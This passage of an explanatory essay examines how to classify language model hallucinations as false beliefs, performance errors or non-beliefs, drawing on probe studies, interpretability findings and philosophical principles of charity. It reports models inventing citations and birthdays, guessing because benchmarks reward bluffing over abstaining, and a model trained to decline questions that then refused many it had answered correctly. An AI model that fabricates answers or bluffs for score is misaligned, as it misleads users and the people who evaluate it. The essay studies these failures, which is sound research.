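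The effect on errors was small, however, and the researchers supplied the answers that the probe scored. The scores show how a model represents a misconception it reads, which may differ from how it represents its own false answer while generating it. An assessor therefore cannot rule out a false belief just because a probe trained on labelled misconceptions classifies the statement as false.

### Correctness and the model's own judgement

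A model usually accepts its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a probe that detects the model's opinion of an answer is hard to tell apart from one that detects whether the answer is true. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two by looking at cases where the model's opinion of its answer is wrong. For example, a model might wrongly answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then, when asked, give an 86% probability that its answer is correct.

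Lu collected eight answers to each question from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The questions were about mathematics or actors in films. For each question with both correct and incorrect answers, Lu picked one of each and asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the model was at least 70% sure of both judgements. Lu took the internal states from the end of each answer, before the model was given the question about correctness.

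The crucial comparison was between wrong answers that the model accepted and correct answers that it rejected. A signal of correctness should score the correct answers higher, while a signal of the model's judgement should score the accepted answers higher. Lu trained simple probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the accepted wrong answers higher, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for ranking them above the rejected correct answers.

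Lu then split the signal into a part associated with the model's judgement and a part associated with correctness. When tested on the other subject, the judgement part predicted the model's judgement with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness part predicted correctness worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.17 to 0.44. Lu found a similar pattern on multiple-choice exam questions and TruthfulQA, which Lu had not used to train the probes. This strengthens the suspicion that the high scores on misconceptions in Cho and colleagues' study depended on the labels.

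Lu's results suggest that probes are poor at catching errors but may be more useful to an assessor who wants to know what a model takes to be true. If a probe mostly follows the model's judgement, it should mark a false belief as true. This is consistent with the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, in which probes mostly classed implanted falsehoods as true.

The signal may still not amount to belief. Lu notes that a model's judgement of an answer may reflect how familiar or fluent the answer is, or a tendency to stand by what the model has already written. Lu also used only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so few of the accepted errors are likely to be stable enough to count as beliefs.

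### Errors with and without a real association

Probes also struggle to separate some errors from correct recall, because the network produces both in much the same way. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but the model has a strong and well-founded association between Obama and Chicago. If the same model gives Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, a name it has no information about, it has no such association to draw on.

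Cheang and colleagues gave a Llama model and a Mistral model 12,293 unfinished sentences of this kind. For each wrong answer, they blocked information about the subject's name from reaching later tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. By this test, 1,406 of Llama's errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

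The associated errors looked very similar to correct answers inside the network. In both cases, the model built a strong representation of the subject and passed it to the point where it produced the answer. For Llama, probes separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 to 0.93 for unassociated errors. The probability the model assigned to its answer was no better than chance at detecting associated errors, with an AUC of 0.49.

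Unassociated errors favour the non-belief classification because the model's answer hardly depends on who the subject is, and the model spreads its probability over many possible answers. A two-category probe represents this poorly because it has to place every statement somewhere between true and false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore uses a probe with more than two categories.

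Associated errors suggest either a false belief or a performance error. The assessor has to go back to neutral questioning to tell which. If a model normally gives Honolulu as Obama's birthplace but answers Chicago once, it has made a performance error. It is much more likely to have a false belief if it learned the wrong birthplace for a minor politician and gives that answer every time.

The difference also affects how well a model can be trained to decline questions it would get wrong. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also about 30% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new cases. Associated errors were more common for well-known subjects, so many users may encounter the errors that are harder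 to prevent.

The test for association is approximate. Many correct answers must fall below the average that Cheang and colleagues used as their cut-off, so some errors they called unassociated may rest on a weaker association. An association with the subject is also not always a belief about the question. For example, a model can link Obama with Chicago without having stored any claim about where Obama was born.

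### Familiar names and invented details

A model may also have an internal signal of whether it recognises the subject of a question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. They found features that distinguish athletes, films and other subjects the model recognises from those it does not. By changing these features, they could make a chatbot refuse to answer questions about a subject it knew, or invent facts about one it didn't.

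In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how such features affect the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead it to say it can't answer are active by default when a user asks a question. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while familiar names activate other features that suppress them. Claude therefore replies that it has no record of an athlete called Michael Batkin, but answers "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features during the question about Batkin, Claude named a sport seemingly at random.

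The researchers also asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. The features for a familiar subject were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by him too.

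So Claude can recognise a name without having the fact the user wants. The risk of invented details should be greatest for names that are familiar enough to suppress the refusal but not familiar enough for the model to have the details. Something similar may have happened when GPT-4o gave a title for Kalai's dissertation, although nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

Claude's answer about Karpathy is better classified as a non-belief, unless other tests show that Claude knows one of his real papers or steadily believes that he wrote the ImageNet paper. As a non-belief, the answer would be an educated guess based on Karpathy's field. The failure of Claude's refusal mechanism isn't enough to make the answer a performance error, because it doesn't show that Claude had the correct information.

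This might well count as an associated error under the test that Cheang and colleagues used, because the guess depends on the name. That is a reason to be careful with their categories, since an associated error may still be a guess, though not a random one.

The mechanism is also only part of the explanation. The researchers often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to affect Claude's answers. Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan. Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and newer ones may handle half-familiar names differently.

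### Whether internal evidence needs behaviour

Lu had to ask the models about their answers to tell what the probes had detected. Friedman and Duede argue that internal evidence generally needs this kind of support. They point out that belief is hard to tell from acceptance, and that a model might believe a statement in some settings but not in others, which probing a fixed list of statements can't reveal.

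Friedman and Duede compare this with research on electric fish, which use electrical signals both to communicate and to find prey. Biologists had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede think researchers should likewise study what models do across many kinds of conversation, and use this to decide what to look for inside them.

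One of their examples is the finding by Peiqi Sui and colleagues that hallucinated text reads more like a story than accurate text does. A developer could use this, without a truth probe, to decide which answers need checking. But it wouldn't help classify the hallucinations, because a false answer that reads like a story may or may not express a belief.

The best reply is that behaviour is ambiguous too, and more so for language models than for people. Goldstein and Levinstein, like Herrmann and Levinstein, contrast this limited evidence with our "perfect internal access" to models. Levinstein and Herrmann add that a model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or leaves out. If an assessor raises the stakes to find out whether a model believes a reference or only accepts it, the model may become more cautious simply because people write more cautiously when the stakes are high.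 No prompt can fully remove this problem.

Conversation alone can't distinguish a model that is really reporting on its internal state from one that is making up a plausible report. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* shows how access to the model's internals can help. The researchers inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and checked whether the model noticed it. This let them compare the model's report with a known internal fact. In some cases, the model noticed the concept and named it correctly.

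This reply succeeds against the view that behaviour is enough, but behavioural evidence is still necessary, since the researchers had to see what the model said. "Perfect internal access" is also an overstatement, because researchers can easily be wrong about what the numbers in a network represent, as the history of truth probes shows.

Clear behavioural evidence should count for more than a probe's reading. If a model says once that Obama was born in Chicago but says Honolulu in twenty fresh conversations, a probe that marks "Chicago" as true is a poor reason to call the error a false belief. A probe is more useful when two explanations predict the same answers. If a model repeats a myth about the brain whenever someone asks, and its answers about brain injuries are too mixed to show whether it believes the myth, a probe trained on other subjects could provide some evidence. That evidence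 would be stronger if changing the signal the probe reads also changed the model's advice about brain injuries.

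## When to conclude that no belief was expressed

Language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, but DeepSeek-V3 invented three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. To classify one of these invented birthdays as a non-belief, an assessor has to establish that the answer expressed no view about when Kalai was born, whatever the model's other answers express. People often confuse this with the broader claim that language models never have beliefs, for which the arguments are better known. The broader claim may be true, but it applies equally to a correct answer about Einstein, so it can't separate one hallucination from another.

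### Indifference to truth

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth to hide it. One of their examples is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

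Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth, and any intentions it does have reflect its design, because its developers built it to produce convincing text. They call its output soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are less confident that ChatGPT meets this condition, but they think its function of imitating a person with something to say could count as such an intention.

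*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, adds that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when its statements are true. The label "bullshitting" therefore covers the right answer about Einstein as well as the wrong ones about Kalai. Indifference to the truth is also different from lack of belief, since a politician who doesn't care about the truth may still believe a particular slogan.

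*The Polite Liar* (2025) bases a newer version of the argument on training with human preferences, which it says rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but gives truth no weight. This claim is too strong. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, list accuracy among the aims of this training, and Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Even the right-or-wrong tests that encourage bluffing reward correct answers.

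When a model stops repeating a popular myth, it moves away from what people commonly write and towards the truth, so its accuracy can't be explained only by people mostly writing true things. Smolin and Wilder provide further evidence against the general claim. They used one number to represent a model's degree of belief in each case, then checked whether the true outcome was still related to the model's answers after accounting for that number. For capable models, little relation remained, so nearly all the influence of truth on the answers passed through the number. Their formula also predicted the best models' answers on a third subject after being fitted to two others, and adding a second number brought no detectable improvement.

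*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, among pretrained models from five families, the larger and more capable ones updated their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem when given new evidence. These findings count against the view that truth has no bearing on what models say, though they would not persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness.

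*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measures indifference to truth with a score called the Bullshit Index. This is more useful to an assessor because the degree of indifference can differ between models and between kinds of answer.

### Whether a model can represent a claim

Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, argues that language models have no internal representation of whole propositions, which is a more basic lack than having no concern for truth. Only a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France, can be true or false, and a model represents meaning at the level of tokens. On this view, truth can't constrain what the model generates. Better training data would not solve this, because a model given only true sentences would still have no way to represent them as true.

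Mácha agrees that hallucinations resemble bullshit but points out that a human bullshitter understands what truth is and could choose to respect it, whereas a model has no concept of truth to disregard. This is a more direct argument for non-belief than the argument from indifference, because a system without propositions has nothing to believe.

Producing text one token at a time doesn't show that a model lacks propositions, since people also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues observe. Whether a model has propositions depends on the internal states behind its words. When Slocum and colleagues implanted a false oven temperature in a model, it affected the model's work on tasks that never mentioned it. This is hard to explain unless the model stored something that works like a claim about ovens.

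Mácha could cite the trouble truth probes have with negation, because a system that represents a proposition should treat its negation as the opposite. However, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities read from models' internal states rarely obeyed the laws of probability exactly, but generally needed only modest adjustments to do so. This suggests that models do represent some claims, though imperfectly.

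Mácha also thinks that Chalmers underrates how common hallucinations are when he proposes to find propositions in a network's middle layers. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject such arguments from error. In any case, a model could often make errors about obscure people and still represent many claims about famous ones.

### Make-believe and plain descriptions

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, reaches a similar conclusion from theories of language. On several widely held theories, words have meaning only if the speaker intends to communicate, follows social conventions or has the right causal connection to what the words refer to. Chatbots seem not to meet these conditions, so their output is literally meaningless. A chatbot that invents a birthday would then express no belief, because its words state nothing.

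Mallory thinks that users make believe that the output is meaningful, and that they can learn from it this way. Similarly, someone can learn where the town of Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot and hearing that Crotone is on the arch. This approach explains how people can use chatbots sensibly without being deluded about them.

But a language model's network could represent things even if its output means nothing. Mallory allows that a parrot's brain may do so even if its speech is meaningless. An assessor could therefore accept fictionalism and still ask whether the network represents 3 July as Kalai's birthday.

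Mallory also compares chatbots to scientific instruments, which suggests that the three classifications would be useful even if we didn't attribute beliefs to chatbots. A thermometer may give a wrong reading because its calibration is off, because the temperature is outside its range, or because it measures correctly but has a faulty display. A thermometer has no beliefs, but someone repairing it still needs to know which of these problems caused the error.

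Pantsar and Fabry prefer to avoid mental metaphors. They object that soft bullshit presupposes an agenda, which ChatGPT does not have. They also think the argument for hard bullshit changes the subject, first from whether ChatGPT has intentions to whether it can be described as having them, and then from ChatGPT's intentions to its developers'. They ask what anyone would lose by calling an error "factually incorrect".

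They would lose the distinction between a learned misconception, a guess and a lapse, all of which are factually incorrect. An engineer could call them "stable errors", "unsupported answers" and "retrieval failures" instead, but would need the same tests to tell them apart. Pantsar and Fabry's objection is a good reason to choose words carefully, but the errors still need to be classified.

### Why a model guesses

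An answer can be a guess even if the model has many beliefs about other things. Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining leads to guesses by comparing two tasks: producing a valid statement and recognising one. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of errors when it generates text then has a lower limit:

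error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − calibration gap

A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. The second term is therefore 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.005. If the model sorts 10% of the statements wrongly, its error rate must be at least 0.20 − 0.005 = 0.195, minus the calibration gap.

The calibration gap is the difference between the share of real statements and the share of the model's statements to which the model assigns a probability above the cut-off. If 70% of real statements but 75% of the model's statements are above it, the gap is 0.05. Pretraining tends to keep the gap small, because a model with a large gap could fit the training text better just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

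Correct birthdays are hard to tell from incorrect ones because birthdays follow no pattern. A model can learn from many examples that "Greatings" is a misspelling, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out Kalai's. If the training text never gives the date, or the model has failed to retain it, every date looks about equally plausible. Removing falsehoods from the text won't supply the missing date.

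Facts that appear only once indicate how many others are missing. Alan Turing devised an estimate of this kind. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things seen only once, about 20% of further observations will probably be of things not yet seen. The minimum hallucination rate for birthdays is based on this estimate.

Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that every possible system must hallucinate. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could avoid errors by responding "I don't know" to every other question. But it would be a poor model of ordinary text, and pretraining is meant to produce a good one.

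### What a wrong answer costs

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but when a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer would still earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero.

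If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. For example, if t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average if it answered, so it should abstain. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

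| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Random birthday (1 in 365) | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.99 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.97 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

At a confidence threshold of zero, answering never scores worse than abstaining, so an answer shows only that the model found no better guess. An assessor can learn more by asking the same question in separate conversations with different thresholds. If the model gives a wrong date for Kalai's birthday at a threshold of zero but abstains at 0.5, the date was probably a guess. If it still gives the same date at 0.9, a false belief becomes more likely.

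This test works only if the model adjusts to the threshold. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three dates even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Smolin and Wilder found that their most capable models came close to acting on a consistent threshold, while weaker models' choices were much noisier. An assessor should first try the thresholds on questions where the model's accuracy is known.

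### No belief or a weak one

Calling an answer a guess does not settle whether it expresses a belief. In their mathematics, Kalai and colleagues themselves represent the test-taker's beliefs as probabilities for the possible answers. Someone who guesses that David Fincher directed Fight Club may have no settled opinion but still think Fincher more likely than anyone else.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models have them, the usual ways of measuring them may fail.

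One method is to ask the same question many times. Suppose we ask a model 100 times who directed Fight Club, and it answers David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times. These answers are compatible with two interpretations. The model may have a credence of about 40% that it was Fincher, or it may have no view about the director and be choosing at random among names that fit the question.

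The spread also depends on settings outside the model. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. If each name were a single token, changing the temperature from 1 to T would change the probabilities as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all the answers

At a temperature of 0.1, Fincher's share would rise from 40% to 79%, while Coppola's would fall to 21% and Tarantino's to under 1%. Another setting, which restricts the choice to the most probable tokens, could make the model answer Fincher every time. Neither setting changes the weights, so it would be odd to say that the model had become more confident.

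Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and allowing every token to be chosen. This removes the distortion, but they say we would still need a reason to think the spread reflects a credence. Reading the probability of "Yes" directly is also difficult, because the model might say "sure" or "probably" instead, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

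Inferring a model's confidence from repeated answers assumes that the model gives each answer at a rate that matches the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call this assumption "sampling faithfulness" in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They tested whether confidence inferred in this way is coherent. A model should be no more confident about where the director of *Fight Club* was born than about where David Fincher was born, because the first question also requires identifying the director. They asked a Qwen model pairs of questions with this structure, collected 16 answers to each, and measured confidence by how many answers agreed.

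In 31% of pairs, the model was more confident on the harder question. Chance differences between the sets of answers probably explain some of these cases. The rest could mean that the model's credences are incoherent, or that its answers don't reflect its credences. Either possibility makes it risky to read 40 answers out of 100 as 40% belief.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a number does not reliably solve this problem. In the same study by Matta and colleagues, the model's stated confidence was nearly always extreme, and it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one only 56% of the time. Stated probabilities worked much better for Smolin and Wilder, but their models had the relevant evidence in the prompt, while the model in the Matta study had to answer short factual questions from memory.

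Even if models have credences, an invented birthday may not express a belief that the date is right. If DeepSeek-V3 gave every date a probability of 1 in 365, it would consider 3 July almost certainly wrong. Its only relevant belief would be that no particular date is likely, which the answer "3 July" does not express. Calling the answer a weak belief would be misleading, because the model would be no more confident in 3 July than in any other date.

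In the Fincher example, however, a real credence of 40% in one director would show that the model had relevant information, because there are thousands of film directors. An assessor should report this as a weak belief that the model stated too confidently. By contrast, a credence of 50% on a yes-or-no question may reflect no information. The assessor should therefore compare the model's confidence with the confidence that the form of the question alone would justify, instead of using one cut-off for every case.

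Three answers are too few to make this comparison. Three random dates would all differ more than 99% of the time. But if a model gave one date half the time and spread its other answers thinly over the rest of the year, three answers would still all differ about half the time. DeepSeek-V3's three dates are good evidence against a firm belief in any one of them, but they can't rule out a preference that more samples would reveal.

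### Signs of non-belief and when they mislead

An assessor should look for positive evidence of non-belief, because failing to find a false belief or a performance error may only mean that the tests were weak. The table lists four signs and, for each, another explanation to rule out.

| Sign that favours non-belief | What else could produce it |
|---|---|
| Answers vary widely across fresh conversations, and none is clearly preferred | The model has a vague belief, or needs more reasoning to reach the answer |
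| The model gives the same kind of answer when a made-up name replaces the real one | The answer follows from a general belief that applies to both names |
| The model abstains once a wrong answer has a moderate cost | Training has made the model reluctant to give answers it considers likely |
| The answer does not fit the model's answers to related questions | The model learned this one claim in isolation |

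An assessor can miss a vague belief by asking for a precise answer. Suppose a model correctly believes that Kalai was born in autumn but has no information about the day. If asked for a day and month, it would give scattered dates, and the assessor might conclude that it had no relevant belief. Asking for the season would reveal the mistake. DeepSeek-V3's dates were in January, June and July, so they don't suggest such a belief, but a few direct questions about the season would be a better test.

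Some scattered answers are performance errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The correct answer is 1, and DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, reliably counts letters by spelling the word out. An assessor should therefore let DeepSeek-V3 spell out the word before concluding from the variation that it was guessing. If it then counted correctly, the original answers would be better classified as performance errors.

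**Related questions** can help to separate a guess from a belief. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses a model's answers about neighbouring facts to estimate whether an answer belongs to a structured set of beliefs or stands alone. Suppose a model with a structured belief would answer each of three related questions consistently 90% of the time, and a guessing model would do so 30% of the time. If the odds start even, three consistent answers raise the odds of a structured belief to (0.9 ÷ 0.3)³, or 27 to 1. Three inconsistent answers raise the odds of a guess to (0.7 ÷ 0.1)³, or 343 to 1.

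These odds hold only if each answer is independent evidence, so each question needs a fresh conversation. The questions also have to depend on the disputed claim. GPT-4o named Kalai's university correctly, but this shows only that it had some information about Kalai, which is little reason to think it believed the boosting title.

A model can also repeat a guess consistently enough for it to look like a belief. A model with no information about someone's birthday may often answer 1 January because that date is a common default in forms and databases. The assessor can check for this by asking for the birthdays of several other obscure people. If the model gives most of them the same date, it is probably a default answer to birthday questions rather than a belief about any of them.

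## Choosing a classification: how much charity to extend

The results of all these tests can still fit more than one classification. For example, a model might give a wrong title in most conversations and the right one in a few, without relying on either. An assessor then has to decide how much truth and good sense to credit the model with. Philosophers have long faced the same problem when interpreting people, and many have adopted some form of the principle of charity.

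### Charity, rationality and humanity

As Jackman recounts, the philosopher N. L. Wilson first proposed charity as a rule about names. If it is unclear whom a name refers to, the interpreter should choose the individual that makes the most of the speaker's statements true. The rule works well for the operations research title that GPT-4 invented and attributed to Hillier and Lieberman. Much of the text GPT-4 would generate about that book is probably true of their real one, so by Wilson's rule GPT-4 was referring to the real book and got its title slightly wrong. The rule doesn't help with the avatars article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", because there is no real article of which many of the model's statements are true.

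The philosopher Donald Davidson made charity a condition of understanding anyone. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with one mast in a different position. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they are more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently than to have mistaken the boat. An interpreter needs to know what people believe to work out what their words mean, and vice versa. The only way to start is to assume that they are right about most things, so Davidson says that charity is "forced on us". He still allows for errors that the interpreter can explain.

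Davidson's charity allows some statements to be false. We can recognise the Smith and Doe reference as false only because the model uses words such as "article" and "author" as we do and makes mostly true statements about publishing. Ludwig gives a similar example in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*: nobody can believe that there is a gun in a drawer without also believing that guns fire bullets and drawers open. A capable model easily meets this condition for articles in general, but that doesn't show that it believes the Smith and Doe article exists.

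Models answer questions about whether a cited work exists and who wrote it, so they use citations as names of particular works. It would therefore be too charitable to treat the reference like the yawl and say that, for the model, a citation only means "there is probably some research like this", even though that reading would make the statement true.

Under Daniel Dennett's version of charity, an interpreter starts by assuming that a system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate as the evidence requires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls this approach the intentional stance. The interpreter works out what a rational agent in the system's position ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will act accordingly. The interpreter assumes by default that the agent believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special history,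 made up mostly of true beliefs, as when someone believes a falsehood because a clever and honest friend told them it was true.

Dennett tells of a man who rang a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. We would need quite a story about how the man came to believe that rabbits are birds before we accepted that he really did. An assessor should likewise ask how a model came to believe in an invented reference before classifying it as a false belief. There is such an explanation for the wrong title of the AugMix paper, but nobody has found one for the Smith and Doe article.

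Dennett also points out that language often forces people to be more specific than their beliefs are. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Citations similarly require authors, a year and page numbers. A model might believe only that someone has studied avatars, and the format would still lead it to produce these details. In that case, the vague belief may be true, while the details express no belief.

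The philosopher Richard Grandy proposed an alternative to charity in 1973. Suppose a guest at a party says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man in view with a martini glass is drinking water from it and isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a real martini in the garden, out of sight. An interpreter who maximises truth would say that the guest is right about the man in the garden. Grandy thinks the more sensible interpretation is that the guest is wrong about the man in view, because anyone could make that mistake. Under the resulting rule, as defined in MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, interpreters attribute the beliefs and desires that they suppose they would have in the speaker's circumstances.

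To apply the principle of humanity to an invented citation, we can imagine a student taking a closed-book exam that requires a reference and has no penalty for wrong answers. A student who couldn't remember a reference might well make one up and wouldn't believe afterwards that it was real, so the principle favours non-belief. If the student had read the same wrong title in every textbook, the principle would favour a false belief.

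Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, defends a similar account, in which we can comfortably attribute a belief to someone who makes an error only when we can imagine making that error ourselves. This test works well between people, but it may be unfair to a system that learned in a very different way.

### How much truth to presume

Ludwig separates charity into coherence, which requires the interpreter to find the speaker largely rational, and correspondence, which requires finding the speaker's beliefs about their surroundings largely true. He thinks coherence follows from what it is to be an agent, but doubts Davidson's argument for correspondence. That argument works only if every possible speaker could interpret every other speaker in any circumstances, which is more than communication requires. In practice, we can rely on other people having bodies, minds and surroundings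 like ours, but we can't rely on this with a language model.

Training rewards accurate prediction, but this may not be another reason to presume truth, because training can also favour guessing when a wrong answer is penalised no more than "I don't know". Stich answers a similar argument about evolution with experiments on rats. After eating food with a distinctive flavour and then receiving a large dose of radiation, the rats avoided that flavour, even when the radiation came up to 12 hours later. They behaved as if the food had made them ill. Stich suspects that this inference is usually wrong in the wild too, because many illnesses don't come from food. Natural selection could still favour it, because needlessly avoiding a food does a rat little harm.

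The presumption of truth should therefore depend on how accurate the model is on similar questions. It should be strong for answers about capital cities and much weaker for references given from memory, which recent models still often invent.

### What each classification costs

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, 150 correctly and 50 incorrectly. The table shows what happens if an assessor gives all 50 errors the same classification and counts every correct answer as a belief.

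| Classification of the 50 errors | Beliefs attributed | Share that are true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 200 | 75% | The model has 50 mistaken beliefs, and each needs a history |
| Non-belief | 150 | 100% | The assessor discards 50 confident statements as evidence of belief |
| Performance error | 200 | 100% | The assessor has to find what interfered with 50 answers |

A rule that only maximised truth would never classify an error as a false belief, because classifying it as a non-belief or a performance error would always score better. This is a good reason to prefer Grandy's rule, which allows an error to be classified as a false belief when it is easy to explain.

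Classifying the errors as non-beliefs also reduces the number of beliefs an assessor can attribute by more than the table suggests. If the questions had yes-or-no answers and the model guessed 50 of them incorrectly, it probably guessed about 50 others correctly. Those correct guesses don't express beliefs either, so the assessor should attribute about 100 beliefs, not 150. An assessor who counts every correct answer as a belief and every error as a guess is using an answer's correctness to decide whether the model believed it.

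In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) describe a similar choice about abilities. A gang hires a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If the safecracker can open mechanical and digital locks but never biometric ones, the gang should credit the safecracker only with the ability to open the first two kinds, and choose banks that use them. If the drill slipped, it makes more sense to say that the safecracker can open safes but failed this time. The gang could also say only that the safecracker can perform the motions of safecracking, which would never be wrong but wouldn't help them plan a robbery.

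If we say that a model knows famous articles but guesses at obscure ones, readers can tell which references they should check. Saying only that it produces text that looks like references is safe but predicts little.

### Whether hallucinations show that models have no beliefs

Some critics conclude from hallucinations that models have no beliefs at all. They argue that real beliefs are fairly consistent and respond to reality, whereas models often produce statements that are inconsistent and unresponsive to it. If they are right, every hallucination is a non-belief.

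Cappelen and Dever adapt an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. It answered that Dave Yeates walked across the exposed seabed in 1975 in about 5 hours and 2 minutes. They then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, and it said no, because the Channel is too wide and deep. Hofstadter concluded from similar answers that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

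Cappelen and Dever reply that people also contradict themselves and make things up. Eight-year-olds do so constantly, and nobody doubts that they have beliefs. A critic therefore has to explain what is special about a model's errors, and Cappelen and Dever consider three possible answers.

One objection to extending charity is that models make too many errors. GPT-4 could answer 79% of questions such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of questions in the other direction, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. On puzzles about rearranging coloured blocks, GPT-3 produced a workable plan 1% of the time, compared with 78% for people. Cappelen and Dever point out that people also find reversed questions harder, and that a later model was already much better at the block puzzles. They ask which tasks should count, since any success rate depends on how hard the questions are. Children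 sometimes plan better than adults, but we don't conclude that those adults can't plan.

This is their strongest reply, and progress since then has strengthened it. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes coding agents that divide a large task into steps, test their work and change their plans when something fails. Calderon and colleagues also found that difficulty with the reversed questions was partly a problem of recall.

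Some hallucinations seem too wild to be ordinary mistakes. Saying that St. Louis is the capital of Missouri is an ordinary mistake (the capital is Jefferson City), but someone who answers "grilled cheese sandwiches" doesn't seem to have understood the question. ChatGPT's answer about the record for walking across the Channel seems closer to the second case. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also give wild answers when they are distracted or ill, and that such an answer is less worrying once we can explain it. The question about the record assumes that someone has walked across the Channel, so no name or time can be correct. If ChatGPT has a powerful compulsion to do what users ask, it will give a nonsensical answer rather than none.

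There is some evidence for this explanation, because ChatGPT contradicted its claim as soon as the question no longer assumed that the crossing was possible. A second answer in the same conversation is stronger evidence when it disagrees with the first than when it agrees, since the earlier text would normally encourage agreement. So ChatGPT probably had the information that nobody can walk across.

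But the compulsion is speculative. In ordinary text, a name and a time usually follow a question about a world record, so a model could produce both without any desire to please. Another possible cause is that the English Channel is a very familiar name. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar names suppressed the model's tendency to decline to answer.

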